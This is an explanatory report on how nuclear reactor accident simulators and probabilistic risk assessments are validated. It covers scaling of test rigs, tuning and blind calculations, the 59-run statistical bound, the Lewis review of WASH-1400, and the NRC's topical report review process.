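### Small experiments and a large reactor

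The NRC requires the developer to validate the code against two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests isolate one phenomenon or a few, for example by releasing hot pressurised water through a nozzle and measuring the flow. They show whether each physical model in the code works and how uncertain it is. Integral tests, such as those in the Loss of Fluid Test reactor in Idaho, let most of the important phenomena interact and show whether the code predicts the interactions correctly.

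A code can pass tests of individual processes and still fail an integral test of the whole system. It might accurately predict the flow through a nozzle when the experimenters supply the pressure, but in an accident simulation it has to calculate the pressure, which depends on how much water has already escaped. The developers of CATHARE, a French accident simulator, test its overall performance on integral experiments late in validation, according to *Screening and metamodeling of computer experiments with functional outputs* (2010).

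Real plants also provide some data, but regulators differ on how much weight to give them. The NRC normally treats calculations of plant events only as supporting evidence, because plant instruments are seldom detailed enough to test a particular model. ONR wants validation reports to include data from start-up tests and operating incidents where practical. These data come from full-size plants, so they don't need to be scaled up, but they include few severe accidents.

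Scaling is difficult because a small test facility can't reproduce every aspect of a reactor at once. Engineers describe the balance of forces in a flow with dimensionless numbers and try to match the reactor's values in the test. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscous friction and, for a given fluid, is proportional to speed times pipe diameter. A test pipe with a quarter of the diameter therefore needs four times the speed to match the reactor's Reynolds number.

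Matching the effect of gravity requires a different speed. Whether steam and water form layers in a horizontal pipe depends partly on the Froude number, which compares inertia with gravity and is proportional to speed divided by the square root of the diameter. The quarter-size pipe matches the full-size Froude number at half the speed. With the same fluid under the same conditions, the two required speeds differ by a factor of eight, so the designer has to choose one.

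Hot metal also heats the water much more in a small test vessel than it would in the reactor. A vessel built at one-tenth scale in every dimension has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the wall area, so each litre of water touches ten times as much wall.

Designers of scaled test rigs preserve the balances that matter most and accept distortion elsewhere. According to ONR, the dominant phenomena change from one phase of an accident to the next, so the right scaling changes too. A rig may represent the first pressure drop well but the clearing of the loop seal badly. The NRC requires the applicant to identify such distortions and evaluate their effect on the assessment.

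Testing a code against experiments of several sizes helps an analyst estimate its error for a full-size reactor. If the error is about the same in a small rig and a larger one, the analyst has some reason to expect a similar error in the reactor. If the error grows with size, the analyst has to allow for a still larger error in the reactor.

The code's grid complicates this comparison. An analyst may divide a small rig into small cells and a reactor into much larger ones, so the numerical error changes along with the physical scale. *Using Deep Learning to Explore Local Physical Similarity for Global-scale Bridging* (2020) argues that guide 1.203 does not fully consider this effect, and that scaling uncertainty is hard to separate from a code's other errors.

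### Judging whether the model is good enough

Once the developer has the ranking and the data, they can build the evaluation model. Some of its equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and hold very generally. There are more unknowns than equations, so the developer adds closure relationships, which are often approximations that hold over a much narrower range of conditions. The NRC's example is Newton's law of cooling, which relates the heat leaving a surface to the temperature difference between the surface and the fluid. A model that relies on it alone is valid only where thermal radiation is insignificant. That restriction matters in this accident because radiation increases steeply as the cladding gets hotter.

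*An Evaluation Methodology Development and Application Process* (2012), which extends the approach of guide 1.203 to accidents that melt the core, describes the guide's strategy as "top-down, bottom-up". The developer checks each closure relationship against separate-effects tests (bottom-up) and the complete model against integral tests (top-down).

All these checks should use the frozen version of the model, meaning the exact version the applicant submits. The NRC warns that even small changes can affect results nobody expected them to. The code options must also match those in the plant calculation, or the tests would assess a different evaluation model. After industry representatives complained about the burden, the NRC added a graded approach that shortens the process for small changes to an approved method.

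How accurate a code must be depends on the plant, because the combined uncertainty of the code and its application must be smaller than the design margin. Suppose a code predicts a peak cladding temperature of 1,000°C with an uncertainty of 150 degrees. The limit is 1,204°C, which leaves a margin of 204 degrees, so the code is accurate enough. If a more powerful core raises the prediction to 1,100°C, the margin falls to 104 degrees and the same code is no longer accurate enough.

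### How agreement with experiments can mislead

A validation report can show excellent agreement between the code and experiments because its writers chose the experiments that agree. ONR calls these "comfortable" experiments and tells its inspectors to ask why the report excludes others that seem relevant. If twenty tests are relevant and the report presents only the twelve that agree best, each comparison may be accurate while the report as a whole is misleading. The remedy is to settle the list of tests before running the code, and it helps if people outside the project draw it up.

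Tuning also produces false agreement, because one error can hide another. As a simplified example, suppose that the core in a test rig stays uncovered for 400 seconds and the cladding heats up by 1 degree a second, for a total rise of 400 degrees. In the code's calculation, the core uncovers 100 seconds too early, so the cladding heats up for 500 seconds. To improve the fit, the developer lowers the heating rate to 0.8 degrees a second, which brings the calculated rise down to 400 degrees.

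In the reactor, the core would stay uncovered for 800 seconds and the cladding would heat up by 800 degrees. If the code again predicts that the core is uncovered 100 seconds too early, it calculates 900 seconds of heating at 0.8 degrees per second, a rise of 720 degrees. The two errors cancelled in the rig, but in the reactor they would make the code underestimate the temperature rise by 80 degrees.

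Comparing temperatures alone would have missed both errors, but the water-level record would have revealed them by showing that the core uncovered later than the code predicted. The NRC therefore requires comparisons with all the important measured variables.

Held-out data are a more general protection. The developer sets some experiments aside, finishes and freezes the model, and only then compares the model's predictions with the results of those experiments. Each experiment can provide this protection only once, because if the developer adjusts the model to improve a poor comparison, the experiment has become part of the tuning data and the next check needs new data.

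A code's results can still depend on who runs it, which is called the user effect. Some codes let the user choose among physical models, and a workshop paper in a collection from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2013) discusses this practice under model uncertainty. An analyst who knows the measured temperature can try different models and grids until the result fits, without changing the source code.

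Written guidance reduces this freedom. The NRC expects the user manual to specify which options are acceptable for each kind of licensing calculation. The program should stop with an error message if an input is missing or outside its acceptable range, unless an independent check would catch the problem. In a doctoral thesis on the uncertainty of accident calculations, Kovtonyuk proposes a standard set of documents for each experiment used to test a code. The set includes reference data, a report on the quality of the calculated results, and an engineering handbook for the input model. These documents give a second analyst a much better chance of finding out why the first one obtained a particular result.

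### Calculating without seeing the answer

The strongest protection is to keep the measured results from the analyst. ONR distinguishes three ways to do this. In a pre-test calculation, the analyst predicts the experiment before it takes place and has to assume its starting conditions. In a blind calculation, usually done after the test, the analyst receives the actual starting and boundary conditions but not the results. A double-blind calculation is a blind calculation by an analyst who has never modelled that facility.

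Pre-test, blind and double-blind calculations test slightly different things. When a pre-test prediction fails, the code may be wrong, or the test may have started at a different pressure from the one the analyst assumed. A blind calculation rules out the second explanation because the analyst is given the measured starting conditions but not the results. However, an analyst who has modelled ten earlier tests in the same rig may have learned which grid and options suit it. A double-blind calculation removes that advantage by withholding data from earlier tests as well. It is the closest of the three to the real task, because nobody has tuned a model to a severe accident in the plant under review.

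When several teams use the same code, a blind exercise also shows roughly how large the user effect is. Suppose the measured peak is 1,100°C and five teams predict 900, 940, 980, 1,010 and 1,070. The spread of 170 degrees comes mostly from the users' choices, since they all ran the same program. The average prediction is 120 degrees too low, and all five are low, which suggests a fault in the code or in advice that every team followed. If only the team that predicted 1,070 had taken part, its error of 30 degrees would have given little sign of either problem.

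ONR regards blind and double-blind calculations as particularly important evidence and wants validation reports to include them whenever possible. It also advises its inspectors to consider taking part in relevant exercises run by the NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI). The results of the best-known older experiments are public, so a truly blind exercise generally needs a new experiment or unpublished data, both of which are expensive.

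### Why American rules came to allow realistic calculations

In 1974, the United States adopted rules for this accident that accounted for uncertainty by requiring pessimistic calculations. Appendix K to the regulations set out features that every calculation had to include. Researchers then spent years studying emergency cooling. According to the NRC, they found that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than Appendix K methods predicted, and they could estimate the difference.

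The extra caution forced some plants to operate under restrictions that the research showed to be unnecessary. The NRC also thought that the rules made its staff and the industry spend time on analyses whose assumptions they knew to be unphysical, instead of on matters relevant to safety. In 1983 it began to accept many realistic methods, provided that the legally required features of Appendix K stayed in place. In September 1988 it amended the rules to let applicants choose between Appendix K and a fully realistic model. Applicants who choose the realistic model have to quantify its uncertainty and show a high probability that the accident would stay within the limits.

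This second option is the best-estimate analysis described earlier, often called best-estimate-plus-uncertainty. Its models should predict the average of the experimental data rather than a safe bound on them. The applicant still has to assume that one piece of safety equipment fails and consider a range of pipe breaks, including a complete break of the largest pipe. But the applicant need not combine conditions that could never occur together, such as the uneven power distribution of new fuel and the decay heat of old fuel.

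There were also commercial reasons for the change. *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model* (Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011) links Westinghouse's interest in more realistic analysis of small and intermediate breaks partly to plant owners' need for margin to raise reactor power and operate more flexibly.

Switching to realistic calculations can affect safety because owners can use up the margin they gain. Suppose a conservative calculation gives a peak temperature of 1,150°C, and a realistic one for the same plant gives an upper bound of 1,000°C. The new calculation doesn't change how safe the plant is. But if the owner raises the power until the realistic bound reaches 1,150°C, the calculated margin returns to its old value, and the fuel would get hotter in a real accident than it would have before.

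The NRC's case for allowing realistic analyses is still good, since a regulator can hardly weigh risks sensibly using temperatures it knows are wrong. However, the change makes the estimate of uncertainty much more important. Appendix K does not require applicants to determine the code's uncertainty, and its pessimistic assumptions may cover errors that nobody has identified. A realistic analysis protects against such an error only if the stated uncertainty is wide enough to include it.

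The NRC developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method for making this estimate. Analysts start with a ranked list of phenomena and a frozen version of the code, judge the code's accuracy against tests at several scales, and then carry the uncertainties through a calculation of the plant. ONR explains in its checklist for the method that analysts use a pessimistic bound where data are too scarce or too costly to support a statistical range. An analysis classed as realistic may therefore still contain conservative parts.

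### Where 59 runs come from

Under the "95/95" criterion described earlier, the highest of n random runs can serve as the upper bound if it has at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching the true 95th percentile. That chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.951 for 59, so at least 59 runs are needed.

The method needs 59 runs whether five inputs are uncertain or fifty, and whatever the shape of the distribution of results. It therefore suits simulators that are too slow to run thousands of times.

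The highest of 59 results is rather erratic and can be far above the percentile it is meant to bound. By a similar calculation, an analyst can instead use the second-highest result of 93 runs or the third-highest of 124. These larger samples usually give a steadier bound. They also allow for crashes. If one of 93 runs fails to finish, the analyst can count it as the hottest and use the highest of the other 92. Discarding the failed run would be risky, because a program may be most likely to crash in the most extreme conditions.

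Fifty-nine runs are also enough for only one quantity. American rules limit cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. The maximum for each from 59 runs has a nearly 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 14.5 per cent. With 80 runs, that chance is below 5 per cent.

The mathematical guarantee covers only runs of the code. To apply the result to a reactor, the analyst has to assume that the code describes the reactor correctly, or that the random inputs include a fair allowance for the code's errors. In the tuning example, the code underestimated the temperature rise in the reactor by 80 degrees. If nothing in the inputs allowed for that error, it would affect all 59 runs and the bound calculated from them, and adding more runs wouldn't correct it.

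The input ranges also have to be right. Suppose the results follow a bell curve and the analyst has the correct average, but the chosen ranges make the spread of results half as wide as it should be. A run then has to land about 3.3 standard deviations above the average to reach the true 95th percentile, which happens about once in 2,000 runs. The highest of 59 runs has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching that percentile, but the analyst would still report 95 per cent confidence.

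The separate-effects tests matter again here because they supply the evidence for how uncertain each physical model is. If a developer bases the uncertainty ranges only on experiments that the models already predict well, the ranges will be too narrow. The runs must also be independent random draws, and the analyst must set the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Otherwise, the analyst can keep running the code until the answer is acceptable, as in the earlier example of three sets of 59.

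### Test data for new reactor designs

Developers of new reactors can follow the same process, but they have fewer measurements to work with because the large water-reactor experiments were designed around the plants of their time. Small modular reactors often rely on gravity and natural circulation to move water that older plants move with pumps. Natural circulation forces are weak, so modest errors in modeling friction or heat loss can change the predicted flow considerably. But because these reactors are smaller, test rigs can be closer to full size.

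The CSNI Code Validation Matrix is the international list of suitable experiments for water-cooled reactors, and it relates phenomena to the tests that can check them. *Advancing the CSNI Code Validation Matrix* (2025), from the OECD NEA, reports the first in-person meeting of a task group that is updating the matrix. In September 2025, 42 participants met near Paris and online to discuss phenomena in the reactor's cooling system and containment building. They also held sessions on specific designs, including the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor, and the LDR-50, a small reactor for district heating. An updated matrix would make it harder for the developer of such a reactor to choose only tests that its code is likely to pass, but someone would still have to perform any missing experiments.

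The validation gap is larger for reactors that use other coolants, because formulas fitted to steam and water do not apply to liquid metal or molten salt. *Simulation of Single-Phase Natural Circulation within the BEPU Framework* (2024) applies the usual sequence of ranking phenomena, then using separate-effects and integral tests, to liquid sodium circulating without a pump. It also calls for assessing scaling effects in both detailed and simpler codes.

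At a workshop in Cambridge in summer 2025, the OECD NEA (2025) launched a benchmark for simulations of small water-cooled reactors. The agency already had benchmarks for reactors cooled by gas, sodium, lead and molten salt, and participants discussed another for molten-salt reactors and what private companies need from it. A benchmark gives every team the same problem, which helps to reveal mistakes and user effects. Without measurements, however, it can show only whether the codes agree with one another, and two codes that use the same mistaken formula for heat transfer in molten salt could agree perfectly.

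## Validating risk estimates for events too rare to observe

The developer of a simulator can heat a bundle of rods in a laboratory and compare the measured temperature with the calculated one. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents will happen, and no laboratory can measure a frequency as low as one core-damage accident in 100,000 years of operation. Analysts therefore check the parts of the estimate or compare one analysis with another. Since the 1970s, they have argued about how much these checks support the overall estimate.

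### How much experience a direct test would need

Suppose a reactor design has a constant accident rate of λ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The chance of seeing no accident in N reactor-years is e^(−λN), which is about 5 per cent when λ equals 3/N and lower when λ is higher. If N reactor-years pass without an accident, statisticians therefore take 3/N as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

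By this rule, a plant that runs for 60 years without an accident shows only that its accident rate is probably below 1 in 20 per year. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years and add a little over 400 each year, so reaching that total would take nearly 700 more years. Even the American threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to support.

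Worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, but this average is a poor guide to any one plant, because Chernobyl's design was very different from Western ones and a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The owner of a new plant can reasonably object that these accidents happened to other kinds of reactor, but then can't count those reactors' safe years as evidence.

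### Testing the parts

The inputs to a PRA are easier to test than its output because pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. Under the 3/N rule, 3,000 pump starts without a failure support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per start.

The difficulty comes in combining the inputs. If two such pumps fail independently, both fail one time in a million. But if 2 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake, the pair fails about twenty-one times in a million. Tests of single pumps can't reveal the difference, and confirming a joint failure probability of twenty in a million would take 150,000 simultaneous starts of both pumps without a joint failure.

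Most countries see too few of these common-cause failures to analyse, so they pool their records. Analysts still have to decide what each record means for their own plant. *Nordic/German Working Group on Common cause Failure analysis*, a report by SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, describes a benchmark in which the way people interpreted the data made a significant difference. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986) warns of two errors that analysts can make when they apply data to a system with a different amount of backup equipment. Both make the results extremely pessimistic.

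Near-accidents test larger parts of the model. Suppose a PRA implies that a group of plants should lose outside power and then one emergency generator about twice in ten years, but this happens ten times. The model is almost certainly wrong somewhere, and the analyst can learn this without any core being damaged. However, to estimate a core-damage frequency from near-accidents, the analyst needs the probability that the remaining equipment would also have failed, and that probability comes from the model being tested.

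Estimates of earthquake hazard allow a similar partial check, because weak shaking occurs often enough to compare with predictions. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) for Nuclear Installations* (2024) gives guidance on testing such estimates against observations.

### Different codes on the same problem

Another check is to run the same problem through several codes. Two risk codes given the same fault trees and failure probabilities should produce the same frequency. A disagreement suggests an error in at least one program or different approximations. Agreement is evidence only about the software, because both codes would reproduce any mistake in the trees.

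A PRA therefore needs two separate reviews. The software review, like the one Idaho National Laboratory did of SAPHIRE, checks whether the program calculates correctly, and it needs reviewers who know programming and probability. The model review checks whether the trees and data describe a particular plant, and it needs reviewers who know that plant. A software error can affect every plant whose analysts use the faulty function, while a modelling error usually affects one plant.

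A comparison can reveal more when the codes also contain physical models, as the consequence codes used in Level 3 studies do. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, describe a benchmark in which six organisations from five countries each used a different consequence code. The organisers set a deliberately simple problem, a one-hour release of xenon, iodine and caesium from a stack on flat ground. The teams calculated the results for six classes of atmospheric stability, each with and without rain, at 14 distances from 183 metres to 100 kilometres.

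The codes' predictions of how the material would spread matched closely in unstable air but differed more in stable air, where the results were sensitive to each model's settings. Their dose estimates matched well for the two main ways people would be exposed. Estimates of doses from eating contaminated food varied most, because the codes used different assumptions about the food chain. The final risk estimates had a wider range because they combined the differences from all the earlier steps.

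The user effect was also significant. The teams did the calculations in three rounds and clarified the problem between rounds, which reduced the variation. This was a sensible way to find out how much the codes themselves differed. But an applicant who submits one analysis to a regulator doesn't have five other teams to compare results with, so the spread in the first round is probably a better guide to how far off a single submission could be.

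The same working group is finishing a benchmark on digital control systems, which are hard to represent in fault trees. Five organisations modelled a loss of main feedwater in the same simplified boiling-water reactor.

### Different teams on the same plant

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy tested analysts as well as their tools. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) describes the centre's four exercises, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and whole accident sequences. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) reports that ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany for the common-cause exercise.

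The exercise on human error had the most worrying results. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, including teams from industry, utilities and licensing organisations (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise*). They estimated how likely operators at a German reactor were to make mistakes when running routine tests of the feedwater system, and when responding to a loss of outside power that left them about 40 minutes to act.

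Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, describe how the organisers narrowed the problem of the routine tests in three phases:

- In the first phase, each team used its own methods and data. The teams broke the work into such different steps that nobody could sensibly compare the results.
- In the second, every team analysed the same two mistakes and used the same two methods. The estimates still varied widely.
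- In the third, the organisers specified a single mistake, failing to notice that part of a valve had not closed, and supplied everything except the final probability. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained.

One of the two required methods, THERP, gives analysts tables of error probabilities. Teams sometimes chose different tables, and often chose different entries from the same table. Even after the organisers removed differences in modelling, many of the estimates were several orders of magnitude apart. THERP and the other required method tended to agree, but partly because some teams had used THERP's numbers to calibrate the other method.

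Differences of this size can dominate a PRA. If an accident sequence requires an operator error, and one team puts its probability at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, their estimates of the sequence's frequency will differ by a factor of 100 even if they agree on everything else. Boring and colleagues point out that the exercise compared single values without their uncertainty ranges, so the ranges of some conflicting estimates may have overlapped. The organisers also did not compare the estimates with real operators' performance, so the exercise could not show which team was most accurate.

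Kirwan later compared analysts' estimates with observed error rates. He gave 30 analysts, ten for each of three methods, descriptions of 30 tasks. For all but one task, he had an error rate observed in plants or simulators. On average, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual rate. That is much better than the Ispra results might suggest, though a factor of ten either way still allows a hundredfold range. The analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy. The tasks were mostly maintenance work and didn't include diagnosing an accident, which is where PRA analysts most need help. Researchers have since filled part of that gap by comparing several methods' predictions with the performance of real crews in control-room simulators.

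### Peer review of the plant model

American regulators also rely heavily on peer review, in which experienced risk analysts check a plant's PRA against a standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS). The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a guide issued for trial use, endorses both the standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water and industry guidance on peer review. An older guide helps applicants show that a PRA for a water-cooled reactor is good enough to use.

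The standard sets requirements for each part of the analysis, including initiating events, human error, failure data, fires, floods and earthquakes. The NRC accepts the standard with exceptions, which the guide lists part by part. If a PRA meets the guide, the applicant can expect a less detailed review from the NRC, whose staff can concentrate on the key assumptions. Much of the detailed checking therefore moves from the regulator to the industry's peer reviewers.

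Peer review is the only one of these checks likely to find an omission such as the fire in the shared room. But reviewers generally have the same training and use the same standard as the people whose work they review. They can point out that a model lacks something that good models contain, but they are much less likely to find a hazard that the whole profession has missed. Such hazards are a greater concern for a new type of reactor, because reviewers have few earlier models for comparison.

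Risk analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the possibility that a model leaves out something that contributes to the risk. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, includes both "unknown unknowns" and some known gaps, such as the influence of how well an organisation performs, which probabilistic risk assessments cannot explicitly model. An analyst can give a wide range for the probability of a failure in the model, but has no similar way to put a range on the probability of an accident the model omits.

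### The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study

These arguments go back to the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen led the study, and the NRC published it in October 1975. Its press release put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible House committee, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

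The NRC wanted to make the group independent by balancing its members' opinions. The members included an employee of the electricity industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who was more sceptical than his colleagues. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group. But one member took a senior research post at the NRC the month before the group delivered its report.

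In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered event trees and fault trees sound. They urged the NRC to use them more widely, wherever analysts had adequate data or enough expertise to supply credible judgements. They also credited WASH-1400 with identifying the ways many accidents could unfold and which kinds of accident mattered most.

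The reviewers were much more critical of the study's numbers. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions and nobody could work out their net effect. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which made the risk look higher, but its treatment of common-cause failures may have made the risk look lower. The reviewers were sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They attributed this to sparse data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and statistical methods that were in some cases wrong.

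Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no one can construct a complete set of event trees and fault trees, so analysts have to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributors to risk. The group was not convinced that WASH-1400 had done so for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people, which it had treated as negligible. The group also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to review it.

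In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. If, for example, the relevant reactors had run for 500 reactor-years without a melt, the 3/N rule would put the upper bound at about 1 in 170 per reactor-year. WASH-1400 estimated about 1 in 20,000, so the model alone would have to support a reduction by a factor of about 120.

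The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk. Staff could no longer base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, but they could use them to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account. The NRC still supported wider use of PRA and promised better peer review. Two peer reviews examined the 1989 draft of its next major risk study, one sponsored by the NRC and the other by the American Nuclear Society.

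Some in the field thought that Lewis and his colleagues had criticized the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) too strongly. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of 4. But it also estimates that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which largely supports the Lewis group's main criticism. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), which compares the study with the operating record of reactors, cites an industry report that described the bounds as perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. Lewis made no claim about whether the study had overstated or understated the risk. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report,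 he agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

### Totals and rankings

Von Hippel's doubt suggests that no decision should rest on a total risk estimate that nobody can validate. Defenders of PRA reply that it is mainly useful for showing which weaknesses matter most and which of two designs is safer. An error that affects both sides of a comparison may have little effect on the result.

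Some errors in a PRA don't change which of two designs ranks as safer. Suppose that a PRA gives design A a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year and design B a frequency of 4 in 100,000, and that both models omit a hazard that adds 10 in 100,000. The true figures are 12 and 14, so A is still safer, but its risk is only about 14 per cent lower than B's, not 50 per cent. If only A is exposed to the missing hazard, the true figures are 12 and 4, and the ranking was wrong. In its 1979 instructions, the NRC allowed for this by limiting comparisons to cases that were similar enough.

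Experience partly supports the defenders. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances to normal operation) contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. About ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a transient at Three Mile Island led to a small leak through a valve that stuck open, and the operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. Similar evidence comes from a European benchmark in the chemical industry. Seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant and ranked its hazards differently, but according to Boring and colleagues, they all agreed on the most important ones.

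WASH-1400 treated earthquakes as a negligible part of the risk, but at Fukushima an earthquake and tsunami destroyed three reactors. The accident shows how badly such a ranking could mislead the owner of a more exposed plant, though it doesn't refute the ranking for the American plants the study examined. Dang and colleagues report that many countries afterwards revised their PRAs to deal better with external hazards and combinations of them.

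Regulators have meanwhile gone back to using totals. The American thresholds for core damage frequency are absolute numbers, and all 22 countries that answered the working group's latest survey reported a growing role for PRA. Regulators can reasonably give a total some weight when it is far from the threshold. If the calculated frequency is one in a million, the true frequency could be a hundred times higher and only just reach a threshold of one in ten thousand. If the calculated frequency is 8 in 100,000, a much smaller error would be enough. But this reasoning works only when someone can estimate how large the error might be, which they can't do for a hazard the analysis omitted.

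For that reason regulators also require defence in depth, several independent layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend on foreseeing every accident. Nourbakhsh, an adviser at the NRC writing in a personal capacity, proposes relying on quantitative risk assessment where both the uncertainty and the stakes are low, and on defence in depth where they are high. This seems right, although it gives the PRA total the least influence on decisions about the worst accidents, for which people most want a number.

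### Uncertainty in place of missing data

In *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024) propose Probabilistic Validation, a method that aims to validate at least part of a PRA without the missing measurements. They apply it to simulations that supply inputs to a PRA, such as a model of how a fire spreads through a plant. They don't attempt to validate the PRA's total risk estimate.

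The analysts first list the sources of uncertainty in the simulation, including its inputs, its numerical approximations and the form of its equations. They screen out those that hardly affect the result and carry the others through to the probabilistic risk assessment, using measurements of individual parts of the simulation where these exist. They then compare the resulting range of plant risk with a limit set in advance. If the whole range is safely within the limit, they accept the simulation for that purpose. If not, they rank the uncertainties to find where new data or a better model would help most.

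Bui and colleagues demonstrated the method on a fire simulation within a hypothetical PRA. They are also extending it to AI-based automation in nuclear plants, using an automated fire-monitoring system as the test case.

A practical advantage of the method is that a crude fire model can pass if the plant is well within the limit, much as a less accurate simulator is acceptable when the temperature margin is large. However, the method changes what validation means, because an analyst can accept a simulation based on an uncertainty estimate, without any measurement of the quantity the simulation predicts.

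If a simulation is accepted whenever its upper bound is below the limit, an analyst can pass by overlooking a source of uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10 in 100,000 per year and one analyst calculates an upper bound of 6. A more careful analyst notices that the ventilation might spread smoke to another room, includes that uncertainty, and gets an upper bound of 12. The first simulation passes and the second fails, although the second analyst understands the plant better. Bui and colleagues guard against this by requiring a thorough search for all the important sources of uncertainty before acceptance, and they provide a framework to guide the search. Somebody still has to judge whether the search was thorough, so the completeness problem remains.

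The method also has a gap where data are scarcest. When no measurements of a simulation's output exist, analysts have to estimate the error due to the form of its equations from what they understand about why that error arises. In 2024, Bui and colleagues still listed the technique for this as future work.

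## How the US regulator reviews a code

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide whether the evidence behind an accident-analysis code is good enough. They usually do this by reviewing a topical report, which covers one subject, such as a method for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents, in enough detail for them to judge it separately from any particular plant. Once the NRC approves the report, several applicants can cite it. *Topical Report Process* (2022), the NRC's instructions for staff, presents this as a way to avoid reviewing the same method again for every plant. The company that submits the report pays the full cost of the review unless the NRC grants an exemption.

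### From the first meeting to an approved report

Most companies meet NRC staff before submitting a report, although they don't have to. The company explains what the report will cover and how soon it wants a decision. The staff ask questions and point out weaknesses, but don't commit to a view on whether the method is acceptable. The meetings are most useful for new designs. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports*, new components and methods are often the critical part of a review because they have no precedent or operating record. A developer may therefore ask for a decision on one of them before applying for approval of the whole reactor.

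After the company submits the report, the NRC chooses how to review it. Reviewing a complex report typically takes up to two years, a simpler one about a year, and a minor revision six months to a year. For a complex report, reviewers normally have 60 days to check whether it is complete enough to review in detail. If it isn't, the NRC can refuse to continue the review.

Once the NRC accepts the report, the reviewers start drafting their safety evaluation, leaving "holes" (the instructions' term) where evidence is missing. The holes become requests for additional information, which the company must answer in writing by an agreed date. Reviewers may also audit detailed calculations that the company hasn't submitted. An audit can save time, but the company must then put anything the reviewers rely on into the official record.

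If the answers are still inadequate, the NRC can ask again, restrict the use of the method, suspend the review or end it. The company can also withdraw the report. A restriction may suit both sides, since the company gets its approval and the staff don't have to resolve the open question. That question is then left to whoever reviews the first plant that needs the method outside the restriction.

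NRC lawyers check evaluations for small and advanced reactors before the agency issues them. The company also sees the draft, but NRC staff ask it only to confirm which passages contain commercial secrets. This limits the company's opportunity to negotiate over the findings.

The draft may also go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a standing committee of experts that advises the NRC's commissioners independently of the staff. The committee must report on the safety of a complete reactor design, but it can choose whether to review a topical report. It has no veto, but its letters are public, which makes a serious objection hard to ignore.

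After the staff issue the final evaluation, the company has three to six months to produce an approved version of the report, with "-A" added to its number. This version contains the evaluation and the staff's questions with the company's answers. Applicants can't cite it until the staff have confirmed that its technical content matches what they reviewed. The check matters legally because the NRC can enforce a restriction only if it appears in the approved description of the method, not just in the staff's evaluation.

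The Congressional Review Act can also cause a delay, though it seldom does. An evaluation can count as a federal rule under the Act, and a "major" rule can't take effect for at least 60 days after the NRC notifies Congress.

### What the reviewers look for

Reviewers of accident simulators follow section 15.0.2 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the companion to guide 1.203. The section divides their work into six areas: documentation, the evaluation model, accident scenarios, assessment of the code against experiments, uncertainty, and quality assurance.

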